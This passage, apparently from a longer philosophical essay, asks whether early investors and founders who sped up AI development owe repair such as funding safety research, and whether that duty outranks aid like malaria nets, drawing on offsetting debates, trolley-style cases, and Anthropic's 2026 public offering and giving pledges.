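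In another case, the boater's neighbour Ned is planning to go boating. The boater pays Ned to stay at home and goes out instead. The river is no more toxic than if Ned had gone, but Barry and Cullity still think the boater acts wrongly. To get this result, they compare the river with how it would be if neither man had gone out, so the boater gets no credit for stopping Ned.

Berkey agrees about that case, but thinks the general rule has an absurd consequence. Suppose the river already contains 1,000 units and Ned's trip would add 100. Extracting a unit costs $1, and Ned will stay home if paid $50. The boater, who will also add 100 units, could do any of the following.

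| What the boater pays for | Cost | Toxin left in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting 100 units, while Ned goes boating | $100 | 1,100 units |
| Keeping Ned at home | $50 | 1,100 units |
| Keeping Ned at home and extracting 50 units | $100 | 1,050 units |

Everyone downstream should want the boater to combine the two methods. Yet Barry and Cullity's rule permits him to extract 100 units and forbids the combination, because they give him no credit for stopping Ned and the combination extracts only half of what he released. Berkey instead proposes that people who impose a risk must spend at least as much as it would cost to remove all of that risk themselves, in whatever way reduces the total risk most. This prevents them from spending less because they can stop someone else's wrongdoing. If nobody can remove the toxin at any price, he thinks it is wrong to go boating at all.

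Safety grants look more like paying for stoves than planting trees. Finding a better way to test models for dangerous behaviour makes a catastrophe less likely, but it doesn't slow down the company Ruth invested in or reverse its spending. The system it makes safer will probably come from a company she has never owned a share of. Under Barry and Cullity's rule, she can claim little or no credit for that. Under Berkey's, she may spend all her money on safety grants if they reduce the risk most, but she must spend at least as much as it would cost to take back the risk she added.

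That is hard to price because delay can't be bought directly. But part of what acceleration takes away is time to prepare, and money can buy extra preparation in the time that remains. Suppose a thousand people work on AI safety and an hour of each person's work costs $100. Sixteen minutes of work by all of them would cost about $27,000, and fourteen hours would cost $1.4 million. These sums are small beside the $10 million Ruth plans to give away, but they leave out things that money can't speed up, such as the years a government may need to pass a law, see how it fails and amend it.

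Berkey argues that people who offset their carbon emissions should pay more than the current price. Offsets are cheap partly because few people buy them. If everyone who should offset did so, the cheap projects would soon run out and the price would rise. He thinks a person who pays today's price is taking advantage of everyone who fails to pay, and should pay what it would cost if they all did. Likewise, if most past contributors give nothing to AI safety, the best research groups will have room for Ruth's money, and each dollar will remove more risk. On Berkey's reasoning, she should still give as much as repair would cost her if the other contributors gave too.

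Byrne's argument is more favourable to investors. He distinguishes raising the risk that someone will die from raising the risk that you will kill them. In his example, a gunman is determined to play Russian roulette with Ben, using a revolver with four bullets in eight chambers. Annie secretly swaps it for one with four bullets in six chambers, which raises Ben's chance of dying from one half to two thirds. If Ben dies, the gunman kills him, but Annie has still wronged Ben by making his death more likely. If she also steals one of the bullets, Ben's chance of dying returns to one half. Byrne thinks that she has then not wronged him, even if he is shot.

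He compares this kind of risk to money in a bank account. If someone pays in $1,000 and later moves $1,000 out, it makes no sense to ask whether they were the same dollars. But if Annie fires her gun into the air and the bullet comes down and kills Ben, she has killed him, even if she stopped someone else from firing after she took her shot.

Byrne gives Annie full credit for stealing a bullet from the gunman, so reducing a danger that someone else controls can count in full. Ruth seems to be in Annie's position. AI companies were already taking the risk when she arrived, and she made it somewhat worse without building anything herself. If she now pays for research that reduces the risk by the same amount, then on Byrne's view she can cancel what she did, even if she would have been wrong to leave the risk as it was. Conrad, who founded a frontier developer, may not be able to cancel what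 he did in this way. If his company's own system caused the catastrophe, it would be much more natural to say that he had helped to kill people, and grants for making his rivals' systems safer would be like stopping the other shooter. He should start with the system he is building. The example of the boater who had already agreed to clean the river also applies to him. If Conrad promised the public careful testing when he set up the company, he can't also count the testing as repair.

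Byrne requires that Annie steal the bullet before the gunman pulls the trigger. Saving Ben from one gunman in the morning doesn't entitle her to make another gunman more dangerous in the afternoon. So a contributor can't justify adding to a new danger by pointing to a past one they helped reduce.

### Making an act permissible and paying for it afterwards

*The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, by John, Askell and Wilkinson, describes a man called Marvin who enjoys setting fire to houses. He burns one down with a family of six inside, then gives a large sum to a charity that makes new homes in poor countries safer from fire, and so prevents at least as many deaths. Nobody thinks the donation makes the arson permissible. John and colleagues argue that ordinary carbon offsetting has the same structure, since it also involves hurting some people and protecting different people from a similar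 misfortune. On their view, planting trees to make up for a holiday flight therefore doesn't make the flight permissible.

One objection to the view that only risk matters uses the case of Carolina, a mercenary who fires into the air so that her bullets will come down on a crowd of civilians. Before they land, she repents and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd, where somebody will put it on. She has raised each person's risk and then lowered it by the same amount, yet she has plainly acted wrongly. The case is a good counterexample to the claim that an act is fine if it leaves everyone's risk unchanged, but Barry and Cullity don't make that claim. They say that an act which imposes no extra risk may still be wrong for other reasons, and Carolina's intent to kill is such a reason.

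John and colleagues also pose a dilemma for anyone who thinks that offsetting of this kind ever works. They show that these five claims can't all be true:

- At least one wrong act becomes permissible if the person offsets it by protecting other people from a similar harm.
- Some acts are so wrong that no offset could make them permissible.
- If an offset can make an act permissible, then some offset can do the same for any act that is worse by a negligible amount.
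- If A is at least as wrong as B, and B is at least as wrong as C, then A is at least as wrong as C.
- Between any two acts that clearly differ in how wrong they are, there could be another that falls in between.

A long series of acts, each very slightly worse than the one before, could connect a holiday flight to Marvin's arson. If planting trees makes the flight permissible, then some offset makes the next act permissible, and so on up to the arson. So defenders of offsetting must either accept that Marvin could offset his arson or draw a sharp line somewhere in the series between acts that can be offset and acts that can't. Drawing that line would mean saying, for example, that $10,000 for workplace safety can make up for breaking a colleague's arm, but that no sum could make up for breaking it slightly more badly. John and colleagues would instead conclude that offsetting of this kind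 never works.

The proof is valid, but the third claim is easier to doubt than they allow. "Can be offset" may be a vague expression like "heap", with clear cases at both ends and no exact boundary in between. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough of them does, and we don't conclude that there were never any heaps.

Even if John and colleagues are right that paying for offsets doesn't make a flight permissible, they say that a person who has already taken the flight may be obliged to pay for them. They suspect that people believe in offsetting because they confuse this obligation with permission, as if cleaning up a mess meant there was nothing wrong with making it. Similarly, Marvin owes the family's relatives a great deal, and he owes them more because he has no excuse for the fire.

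John and colleagues suggest a further reason to repair the same kind of harm as one caused, even if different people benefit. People responsible for a type of harm have a duty to signal that it is bad, because this discourages others and can be a first step towards acting together. An early investor who funds work on AI safety signals to other investors that raising the risk from AI is bad, which she wouldn't do by buying bednets. The value of the signal depends on whether others notice it, and they would be more likely to notice a well-known founder than Ruth.

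Ruth is asking what she owes now for the shares she bought in 2021. She may have done nothing wrong that a donation would need to excuse, but the danger remains, as it did for the driver whose pipes were lying in the road. If she is thinking of buying more shares next year and giving half the profit to AI safety research, she is asking whether the donation would make the purchase permissible, and the arguments against offsetting apply in full. She would need to show that the purchase itself is justified, or that the research would remove at least as much risk as the purchase added. She has much less evidence about what the research would achieve than the holidaymaker has about her trees, because nobody can yet measure AI risk the way they can measure tonnes of carbon dioxide.

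## Why repair might bind more strictly than aid

Suppose a safety grant would repair at least part of what Ruth did. She still has only $10 million to give this year, and a malaria charity could use all of it to save children who will otherwise die. Under Premise 5, Ruth has a duty of repair that Daniel does not have, and that duty is stricter than the duty to aid. Either claim can be true without the other, though they are easy to confuse because "special obligation" sounds like "important obligation".

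If you break a window, the duty to fix it is yours in particular, but it isn't strict, because you should save a drowning child first.

Suppose a walker finds a jammed sluice gate, and the rising water will soon drown a village. He can free the gate, though he will probably break his arm. He must do it anyway, even if he promised to meet a friend. But anyone else on that path would have the same duty, so the duty is strict without being agent-relative.

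Barry and Øverland add in *Responding to Global Poverty* that a person who fails in a strict duty must do a lot to make up for it. Someone who breaks an innocent person's leg must accept large sacrifices to put things right, whereas a person who is rude to someone usually need only apologise.

How much a duty can require someone to sacrifice is a separate matter from how much other good it can outweigh. Ruth plans to give away $10 million and keep about $40 million. A duty might require her to give much of the $40 million to AI safety without giving her any reason to give less to malaria. The argument's conclusion is about how she should rank the two causes, so the argument works only if the duty can outweigh other people's needs as well as her own comfort.

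### Your own bomb and a stranger's

Vera plants a bomb in a warehouse that she believes is empty, then learns that a caretaker is asleep inside. Across town, a stranger has planted an identical bomb in another warehouse, where another caretaker is asleep. Vera has time to reach only one bomb. It seems clear that she should go to her own, because if it explodes she will have killed a man, whereas if the stranger's explodes she will have failed to save one.

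Some killings include letting someone die, as Thomson (1985) points out in *The Trolley Problem*. When an act takes time to kill, the person who did it may have a chance to step in, and if she doesn't, she has killed. So although Vera has already acted, her choice now still determines whether she will have killed someone, and not only which man she lets die. If killing is worse than failing to save, she has a stronger reason to go to her own warehouse than a passer-by would have.

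She may also have to accept more danger on the way. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, describes a later view of Thomson's about the driver of a runaway trolley about to run over five people. Thomson thinks the driver must turn the trolley if he can make it kill only himself, and that he would treat the five unjustly if he didn't. A bystander who could save the five only by turning the trolley onto herself has no such duty.

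Ruth's case differs from both Vera's and the driver's. She built nothing, and her money affected the danger only through a company's decisions. She is more like someone who lent Vera the money for parts, believing that Vera would handle explosives more carefully than others in the trade.

### How much more a contributor must pay

Barry and Øverland offer an account that covers people like her. They start with Singer's drowning child and a passer-by called Bill. In *The Implications of Failing to Assist* (2014), they assume Bill must make a moderate sacrifice to save the child. That could include a broken limb, but not the loss of his home or retirement savings. If he had pushed the child in, or knocked them in through carelessness, he would have to sacrifice much more, and other people could force him to.

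Barry and Øverland distinguish how much someone can be required to sacrifice from how much the rescue actually takes. If Bill knocked a child into the water and can pull her out by leaning over, that is all he has to do, even though he would have had to risk much more in rough water. Similarly, Ruth might in principle owe far more than repair would take. Barry and Øverland add that a person should sometimes give up much less than she could be required to, because her efforts would probably fail or make things worse. A contributor who cannot find a safety project likely to work does not have to fund an unpromising one.

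They also think that enabling harm usually creates a less strict duty than doing it, but a stricter one than merely allowing it. If they are right, Ruth owes less than Conrad, who founded the company, and more than Daniel, who stood by. Barry and Øverland apply the same reasoning to people who know that their contribution made no difference to whether the harm occurred. These people have a weaker duty than those who did make a difference, but a significantly stricter one than those who were never involved. So if venture capitalists would have replaced Ruth's investment, her duty is weaker, but still stricter than Daniel's.

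However, a bystander's duty can grow too. Suppose that Bill must accept a burden of up to 10 units to save the child. He could throw her a float, a burden of 1, but he does nothing. The current then carries her into rough water, where saving her would be a burden of 15. Barry and Øverland think he may now have to bear all 15, though he didn't at first, because the increase is partly his fault. They consider taking the difference between his original limit and the burden of throwing the float, which is 9, and adding it to that limit, for a total of 19. They reject this sum as too crude, partly because it would have added nothing for his failure to act if throwing the float had been a burden of 10.

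Barry and Øverland think that affluent people who have consistently failed to help the poor can also come to owe them much more, which is awkward for premise 5. If Ruth and Daniel have both ignored malaria appeals for twenty years, their duty of aid is stricter than it was, and the gap between it and Ruth's duty of repair is narrower. The gap also narrows if the passer-by owed more to begin with. *Barry and Øverland on Singer and assistance-based duties* (2019) argues that they never show their moderate principle to be better than Singer's demanding one. If Singer is right about how much everyone must give, contributors can't owe much more than everyone else.

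*Global deprivation—whose duties?* (2008) raises a more basic objection, that a person has a special responsibility for a bad situation only if he caused it by breaching a duty. Bill breached a duty if he pushed the child, but Ruth may not have if she invested in reasonable good faith. This is Ross's view of reparation again, and it has trouble with the same cases, such as the hiker who rightly broke into the cabin but should still pay for the furniture.

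### Debts and discretion

A debt can restrict how someone uses her money even if it isn't especially urgent. In *The Problem With Discretionary Philanthropy*, Cordelli points out that if the money in my pocket is yours, I don't get to decide whether to return it or give it to someone else, because "Debtors cannot be choosers." So wealthy citizens who owe repair to their deprived fellow citizens may not choose a cause based on their own life history or attachments. They should bring the people they owe as close as possible to where they would have been without the harm, starting with needs that can't wait, such as primary education and maternal care.

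If Ruth has a debt like this and repairing her part of the danger would cost $1 million, she has only $9 million to allocate by comparing causes. She would owe that first million even if it would do more good spent on bednets, just as a borrower must repay a bank even if his neighbour needs the money more. On this view, repair takes priority because the money was never available for other purposes, so nobody has to show that AI safety is the better cause.

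But Cordelli's argument is aimed at donors who follow their own tastes, and the reason to save a dying child doesn't depend on taste. Suppose a man is on his way to repay $5,000 to a well-off friend when he meets someone who will die without a $5,000 operation. It would be wrong to spend the money on a holiday, but it seems that he may pay for the operation, apologise to his friend and go on owing him $5,000. So a debt can take away a donor's freedom to follow her own tastes and still allow her to put an emergency first.

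Ruth may also owe repair to other people, since on Cordelli's view she and Daniel could both owe it simply because they are wealthy citizens. *The Duties of Private Donors* calls this duty transitional, because public institutions should eventually take it over. The duty does not by itself require giving to a malaria charity abroad, but it does mean that Ruth can't justify putting AI safety first simply by calling her grant a debt.

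### The surgeon who poisoned his patients

Thomson describes a surgeon who poisoned five patients to inherit from them and now regrets it. Two of them need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart, and a healthy young man with the right blood type has just come in for a check-up. The surgeon will have murdered five people if he does nothing, but only one if he cuts up the young man to use his organs. Thomson thinks it is clear that he must not operate.

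So the surgeon's duty to his victims, however strict, doesn't permit him to kill somebody else to save them. But Ruth wouldn't kill anyone by funding AI safety. The children with malaria would be no worse off than if she had never existed. Her choice is more like the surgeon's if he has only enough of a drug to save either one of the patients he poisoned or several patients with a fever he didn't cause. He seems to have some extra reason to treat his own victim, but we can't learn from the original case how many fever patients it would take to outweigh that reason.

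Kamm also suggests that someone who will unjustly kill people unless he saves them might be permitted to spend his wealth on saving them, even if this seriously deprives his family. A bystander might not be permitted to deprive his family in this way to save the same people. This supports premise 5, because the potential killer's reason to save the strangers outweighs his family's claims, which would normally come before theirs. But Kamm doesn't specify what the family loses. It is easier to accept that his children must leave an expensive school than that they must go without medicine.

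Kamm also gives a reason to doubt that a strict personal duty outweighs what other people are entitled to. I may take your car without permission if I need it to get someone to hospital. Suppose another person has a duty to drive the patient, but I don't, because I could reasonably have left that to others. Kamm thinks that I may take the car if that person may. The patient's need overrides your right to it. The other person's duty gives him a stronger personal reason to make the trip, but it isn't what justifies using your car. If this is right, Ruth's debt could give her a stronger reason to part with her own money without making the need for AI safety weightier against other people's claims. The comparison isn't exact, because you own the car, whereas the children have no right to Ruth's money in particular, and a need may be easier to override than a right.

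In another of Kamm's cases, a trolley is heading towards eight people. A bystander can turn it left, where it will kill one person, or right, where it will block the path he is about to use to save five others whom nobody else can reach. Kamm thinks he should turn it right and let the five die. This doesn't show that Ruth should put repair ahead of helping more people, because the one person would die from what the bystander does now, while any harm Ruth contributed to comes from shares she bought in 2021.

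Thomson gives a reason to think this difference in time matters. She imagines a second surgeon who has not poisoned anyone yet, and who must either give the poison to five people or kill one person by operating on him. She thinks he may operate but the first surgeon may not, even though the first surgeon too will have killed five people if he doesn't operate. So the duty not to create victims can justify acts that the duty to rescue past victims cannot. Repair may be stricter than aid, but it doesn't seem to be as strict as the duty not to do the harm.

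### Johnson's paradox

Nearly everyone who rejects consequentialism thinks it is wrong to kill one innocent person to stop somebody else from killing five. Scheffler (1985) calls a rule like this an agent-centred restriction and thinks it looks paradoxical, because if killing is so objectionable, it seems we should act so that there is less of it. The usual answer is that each person has a duty not to kill, rather than a duty to reduce the total number of killings, and that the other killer is responsible for the five deaths.

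That answer doesn't cover a choice in which the same person would do the killing on either side. Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, asks what someone should do if she can avoid killing five people only by killing one. If each person's aim were to kill as few people as possible, she should kill the one. Johnson rejects this conclusion. She makes the restriction on killing relative to a time as well as to a person, so that it concerns what an agent does at the moment of choice and not her total over a lifetime. Steuwer, in *Constraints, You, and Your Victims*, reaches the same verdict by appealing to the relation between an agent and the people she would wrong.

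The paradox shows what is wrong with treating repair as a way of improving one's own record. Suppose Conrad wants to release a badly tested model because the profits would pay for research into the dangers of an earlier one. He might say this would reduce the total harm he causes in his life. Under a restriction like Johnson's, he can't justify wrongly endangering people today by pointing to the people he endangered before.

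It also causes trouble for Ruth's side of the argument. If the restriction on endangering people covers only what she does now, she can respect it by doing nothing. Refusing to fund safety research might be a failure to repair, but it would not put anyone in new danger. The argument for strictness therefore can't rest entirely on how wrong it is to kill. It also needs a reason why past victims have a special claim to be rescued. Vera's bomb suggests that they have one, but we still need to find out how much it can outweigh.

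### One against two, five and a thousand

Suppose there are two people in the stranger's warehouse and still only one in Vera's. It seems reasonable for her to go to her own. The caretaker could ask why he should die from a bomb that she planted while she deals with someone else's. With five people in the other warehouse, the answer is much less clear, and a decent person might choose either warehouse. With a thousand, she should surely go to the stranger's, although she will then have killed a man and will owe his family a great deal.

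Philosophers have made similar judgements about killing. In *The Paradox of Deontology* (2021), Bruns takes it to be wrong to murder a rich uncle for charity, even if doing so would stop someone else from murdering two uncles. But he notes that a moderate could accept killing one innocent person to prevent the killing of a thousand. Vera has less to justify, because she is choosing whom to rescue and would not have to kill anyone new. So her special duty should give way for fewer lives than the restriction on killing does.

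People who find these judgements plausible give the special duty extra weight, not absolute priority. Moderate views of this kind need not collapse into consequentialism, a worry Johnson discusses. If Vera may count her own victim as three people, she may save him instead of two strangers, which a consequentialist would forbid if nothing else were at stake. The more serious challenge is to explain why the weight is three and not thirty. "How the duty would change a donor's ranking" covers what different weights would imply.

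The comparison also has to account for uncertainty. Vera knows that her bomb will go off. If it had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of exploding, she should go to the stranger's warehouse even if only one person was in it, unless her own victim counted for a thousand times as much. Ruth doesn't know how much danger she added or how much a grant would remove, so she can't decide what to do just from a case in which both are certain.

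### Whether the cause of a danger matters

A consequentialist thinks Vera should go to the warehouse with more people in it. As Bruns explains, classical act-consequentialism gives everyone the same aims, and who acts matters only if it affects the results. Two deaths are worse than one, no matter who planted the bombs. By the same reasoning, Ruth and Daniel should give to the same charity, and the history of Ruth's money is relevant only if it helps predict what her next grant would achieve.

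A consequentialist can still favour repair for strategic reasons, because people who expect to pay for the dangers they create may be more careful. But the practice of repair must then do more good than the alternatives, so this is not the kind of special duty that premise 5 describes.

The consequentialist view is easy to sympathise with if you imagine being the person in danger. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* objects that distinctions like that between doing and allowing harm do not matter in the right way to potential victims. The caretaker in the stranger's warehouse will be just as dead if Vera leaves him there, and a child with malaria is no better off because Ruth didn't cause the illness.

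One could reply that people do care who harmed them. Once she is safe, a cyclist knocked down by a car wants the driver to pay the hospital and say sorry, and would find it odd if a passer-by did so instead. But while she is still lying in the road, she wants help from whoever can reach her fastest. Her attitude supports making the person responsible bear the cost, but gives much less support to rescuing that person's victims ahead of others in greater need.

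Consequentialism also has difficulty with these cases, since it would require the surgeon to kill the young man if no other effects mattered. Most people who find that intolerable already accept that good results are not enough to make an act right. They could still agree with the consequentialist about Ruth, because it is consistent to think that we may not kill one person to save five but should save the larger number when choosing whom to rescue.

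### Berkey's driver

Even someone who thinks that wrongdoers have special duties to their victims can conclude that other needs should sometimes come first. In *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, Berkey argues for this with the case of Jennifer, who likes to drive aimlessly to clear her head. Her car emits no greenhouse gas, but it emits a mildly carcinogenic gas that breaks down within a quarter of a mile. She avoids crowded areas, but her route passes a few dozen houses in a wealthy neighbourhood. She has driven it five times in the past year, raising each resident's risk of cancer by about one hundredth of one percent.

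Berkey thinks Jennifer has wronged the residents by exposing them to this risk for no good reason. She could cancel the risk for $1,000 by removing as much of the gas from their neighbourhood as she put there. This avoids Stefánsson's objection to carbon offsets, because she would protect the same people she endangered. She could instead pay to remove the same amount of gas from a much poorer neighbourhood where exposure is higher, or give the $1,000 to a malaria charity recommended by GiveWell.

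If a hundred people live in those houses, Jennifer's five drives will cause an average of 0.01 extra cancers. If she gave her $1,000 to the malaria charity, it would save an average of 0.2 to 0.33 lives, at GiveWell's 2021 estimate of $3,000 to $5,000 per life saved. On this rough calculation, the donation would save at least twenty times as many people as the clean-up would spare from cancer.

Berkey concludes that Jennifer does not have a stronger reason to clean up the wealthy neighbourhood than to do much more good elsewhere. He accepts that people who wrong others have distinctive reasons to repair the wrong, but thinks other reasons can outweigh these. She probably still owes the residents an apology, even if she gives them no money.

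Berkey's argument depends on the residents being unjustly advantaged, even after Jennifer has wronged them. They live longer than most people, have more money and free time, and breathe less of the gas, and they would not have all these advantages in a just society. Berkey thinks this weakens their claim on her limited resources. He supposes that Jennifer spends the $1,000 in a poor neighbourhood where cancer rates are 25 times as high. He doesn't think the wealthy residents could justifiably complain that she should have spent it on them.

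The condition holds for some of the people Ruth endangered, such as a banker in Zurich or Ruth herself, but not for a farmer in Malawi, who has no unjust advantage to count against his claim. The farmer's claim is no weaker because the banker is in danger too. If Jennifer's gas had drifted over a poor street as well as a rich one, she could not dismiss the poor residents' complaint by pointing to their rich neighbours. So Berkey's main reason for letting malaria come first does not apply to AI risk as a whole, and a defender of bednets needs another argument. This doesn't prove that repair should win, because Berkey also thinks it is always relevant where money would do the most good.

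The poorest people may supply one themselves, because they are in danger from malaria as well as AI. Suppose that Ruth raised everyone's chance of dying by one in a billion. A girl in rural Malawi has a one in a hundred chance of dying of malaria, and a bed net would halve it. The net would do five million times as much for her as removing all the risk Ruth added. If Ruth owes her repair, the girl's parents could reasonably ask for the net instead. Cordelli says that people don't generally get to choose the form in which others repay them, but Ruth can hardly insist on a form worth five million times less to the girl.

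The net does nothing for a bus driver in Tunis who is neither rich nor at risk from malaria. He still has a claim against Ruth, but only to have her remove a one-in-a-billion risk of death. Compared one at a time, no claim of that size could come before the girl's, even if we multiplied it by a thousand because Ruth caused the danger. The case for putting repair first therefore depends on adding the claims together. They total eight expected deaths, which Ruth would have to compare with the number of children her money could save. Conrad might have raised the risk ten thousand times as much as Ruth did, but even he would do five hundred times as much for the girl by giving her a net as by removing all the risk he added for her.

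## What forms repair can take, and what contributors have done

So far Ruth's repair has been a cheque to a group of safety researchers. But people who do damage usually owe more than money. A driver who knocks down a cyclist should stop, tell the ambulance crew what happened and apologise, and her insurer can't do these things for her. People who helped speed up AI have similar options.

### Six forms of repair

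| Form | What it addresses | Can money replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the contribution | Danger the contributor would otherwise go on adding | No |
| Disclosing what one knows | Other people's ignorance of the danger | No, though money can protect those who speak |
| Apologising | The wrong itself, and the distrust it leaves | No |
| Pressing for limits on development | The time that acceleration took away | Partly |
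| Funding AI safety | The danger that remains, whoever created it | Yes |
| Compensating people already harmed by AI | Losses to particular people | Yes for lost income, much less for a death |

Stopping matters most for people who are still building AI. If Conrad's company makes the world more dangerous, he adds to the danger every working day, however much he gives to safety groups. But he may believe, as Tallinn said in his 2026 interview with Hsu, that a company that slows down alone drops out of the race without stopping it. He then has more reason to arrange a joint slowdown with his rivals than to stop by himself. Ruth has little to stop. If she sells her shares to another investor, the company neither gains nor loses money, though buying new shares from the company would be a fresh contribution.

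Disclosure can be expensive. William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, had planned to leave quietly until he saw the exit terms. Departing staff could lose vested shares worth millions of dollars if they said anything negative about the company. Saunders says OpenAI kept these terms secret from current employees and took steps to undo them only after they became public. A rich contributor could pay the legal costs of people in this position, but some information can only come from those who witnessed the events.

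People give up much less when they warn only in general terms that AI is dangerous. Tallinn thinks many AI company leaders who give such warnings are sincere, but he points out that the warnings also help them recruit, because talented researchers prefer a boss who takes the danger seriously. The public would learn more from test results or board minutes.

An apology seems out of place if Ruth's investment was reasonable. But she could still say publicly what she did, what she expected and how it has turned out, which is close to the accountability that Richard Ngo asks for. If she instead presents her grant as a gift, people will thank her for it, though they wouldn't thank a driver for paying a cyclist's hospital bill after a collision.

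Pressing for limits on AI is the form of repair that comes closest to reversing the acceleration. If a founder brought powerful AI forward by a week, a law or an agreement among companies that delays it by a week restores the lost time. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes the view of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that an extra year or two spent on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Founders can pay campaigners and lawyers to press for limits, but money can't buy the authority a founder has when he tells a legislature that his own company needs restraint.

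Compensation is the most familiar form of repair, and AI companies have already paid some. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The authors were identifiable people with a legal claim, and the company paid because they sued. Families have also sued AI companies over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged, though money can do much less for them. The authors and families need something that Ruth's safety grant doesn't provide, and a contributor who owes them anything owes it in addition to funding safety work.

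### Táíwò's constructive view

Most of these forms try to return people to where they would have been, but the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò thinks reparation should aim to build a just world, which he calls the "constructive view". In *Reconsidering Reparations* (2022), he argues that slavery and colonialism built a world order that still directs advantages to some people and disadvantages to others. On his view, there is no earlier just order to restore, and paying for each past injury would leave in place the system that keeps producing new ones. He thinks the people who inherited the advantages should bear more of the burden of building a just world. He treats this as a liability that doesn't depend on personal guilt, much as a company can owe damages for a product it made carefully.

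Part of Táíwò's view fits AI investors, though he wasn't writing about them. Nobody can return the world to 2015, when no company had a system like GPT-3. Even if Ruth could take back her sixteen minutes, a few companies could still endanger everyone without asking them. Constructive repair would try to change that, for example through laws that require a company to show its system is safe before training a bigger one, or an international body in which Malawi has a vote. This gives contributors a reason to favour political work over technical research, since a better way to test models leaves the same few people in charge of them.

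But the constructive view fits badly with the conclusion that contributors should put AI safety ahead of global aid. In a just world order, children would hardly die for lack of a bednet. If repair means building such an order, buying nets might count as part of it, and so might much else unrelated to what Ruth did. Daniel would also have a share of the work, because he got rich from his garden centres under the same unjust order. Táíwò can say that Ruth's share is larger if she gained more. But then her debt would depend on her wealth, and the argument about AI works only if it depends on the danger.

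### Investing in AI and spending the gains on safety

Hardly anyone who has given away AI money describes the gift as repair. Tallinn describes his approach as a policy, roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that founders can always raise money elsewhere, that he gives away more as he gets richer, and that the world needs his giving most if AI advances quickly. His shares therefore act as a kind of insurance, because they pay out most in the futures where the danger is greatest.

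Tallinn admits that the insurance works badly if powerful AI arrives very soon, because he couldn't easily sell shares in a private company. Much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose listed grants rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. He says that about half his philanthropy is not on that list, and that a shortage of cash has limited the total.

Tallinn had also hoped to influence the companies from inside. By 2023 he had concluded that "Plan A failed", as he told Semafor. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had just asked AI developers in an open letter to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. Anthropic and the other developers he had backed did not sign. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still thought Anthropic was the most careful of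 the developers, but he wasn't sure anyone should be doing such work. He wanted governments to cap the computing power companies could use to train a model.

In his interview with Hsu three years later, Tallinn said he had also tried talking to legislators but hadn't got far with the current American administration. He now puts more effort into building public demand for rules. He has used at least two of the six forms of repair, funding safety and pressing for limits, and has publicly admitted that a plan failed. He does not say he owes any of this, which is consistent with his doubt that his investments made things worse.

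Unlike Ruth's grant, his policy is also forward-looking. He invests expecting to give later, so John and colleagues' objections to offsetting apply to it. They would also apply to Ruth if she bought more shares.

### Anthropic's public offering and its founders' pledge

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, which should in time make it much easier for Tallinn and others to turn their holdings into grants. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion from the sale of 980 million shares at $83 each. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that about 956 million of these were new shares, so Anthropic received nearly all the money, and existing holders who sold in the offering received roughly $2 billion.

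Most of the rest cannot sell yet. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day, but most holders must wait up to 180 days. The founders, and anyone with more than 0.5 percent of the company, must wait up to a year. Meanwhile, Anthropic has committed to buy or lease about $895 billion of goods and services, nearly all of it computing and infrastructure. At least at first, the offering has released far more money for building AI than for repair.

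Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares in the company. The pledges were worth $112 billion at the offering price. As Canelakes (2026) notes in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Anthropic describes them in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled when they will give or to whom. A debtor can't revoke a debt, so the founders have not presented these pledges as payment of anything they may owe.

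*Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) traces the pledge to *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay Amodei published in January 2026. Amodei argues there that people who grow rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences, and he worries about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". He bases this responsibility on having benefited from AI, so it would apply equally to a founder whose company had made AI safer from its first day. His argument also supports spreading the money widely at least as well as it supports funding safety research.

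Amodei seems to have had global aid in mind too. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount* (2026) says he defended philanthropy by pointing to the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the American programme against AIDS. The US Treasury secretary has said that one founder plans to give to a savings scheme for American children.

The pledge barely affects the founders' control of the company. They hold 50.1 percent of the shareholder vote through a special share, and each founder has a say in how it votes as long as he or she keeps 2 percent of the shares held at the time of the offering. A separate trust limits their control because it can appoint most of the board. Still, a founder could give away 98 percent of a fortune and continue to help decide how fast Anthropic builds. That founder's decisions about the company could easily affect the danger more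 than the entire gift.

On the first day of trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe. If Anthropic keeps that promise when a rival is ahead, that may reduce the danger more than the founders' money does. But the promise isn't legally binding either, and the company had already loosened one safety principle that year.

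About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its programme for donating shares. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer employees pledge. TechCrunch, whose figures Canelakes uses, estimated the staff pledges at $23 billion and the matching shares at $53 billion. Employees have equally good reason to use the match whether or not they feel responsible for the AI race, so taking part is weak evidence that they think of it as repair.

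In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic makes a third commitment, to put 5 percent of its shares into a fund that may give to nonprofits or send money directly to particular groups of people, such as workers whom AI might make worse off. Direct payments to people who had lost jobs would be close to compensation, though the company describes the fund as a way to pursue its mission. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so the fund can't do much to press for limits on AI. Anthropic pays for that separately, and in 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

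### Moskovitz, FTX and the OpenAI Foundation

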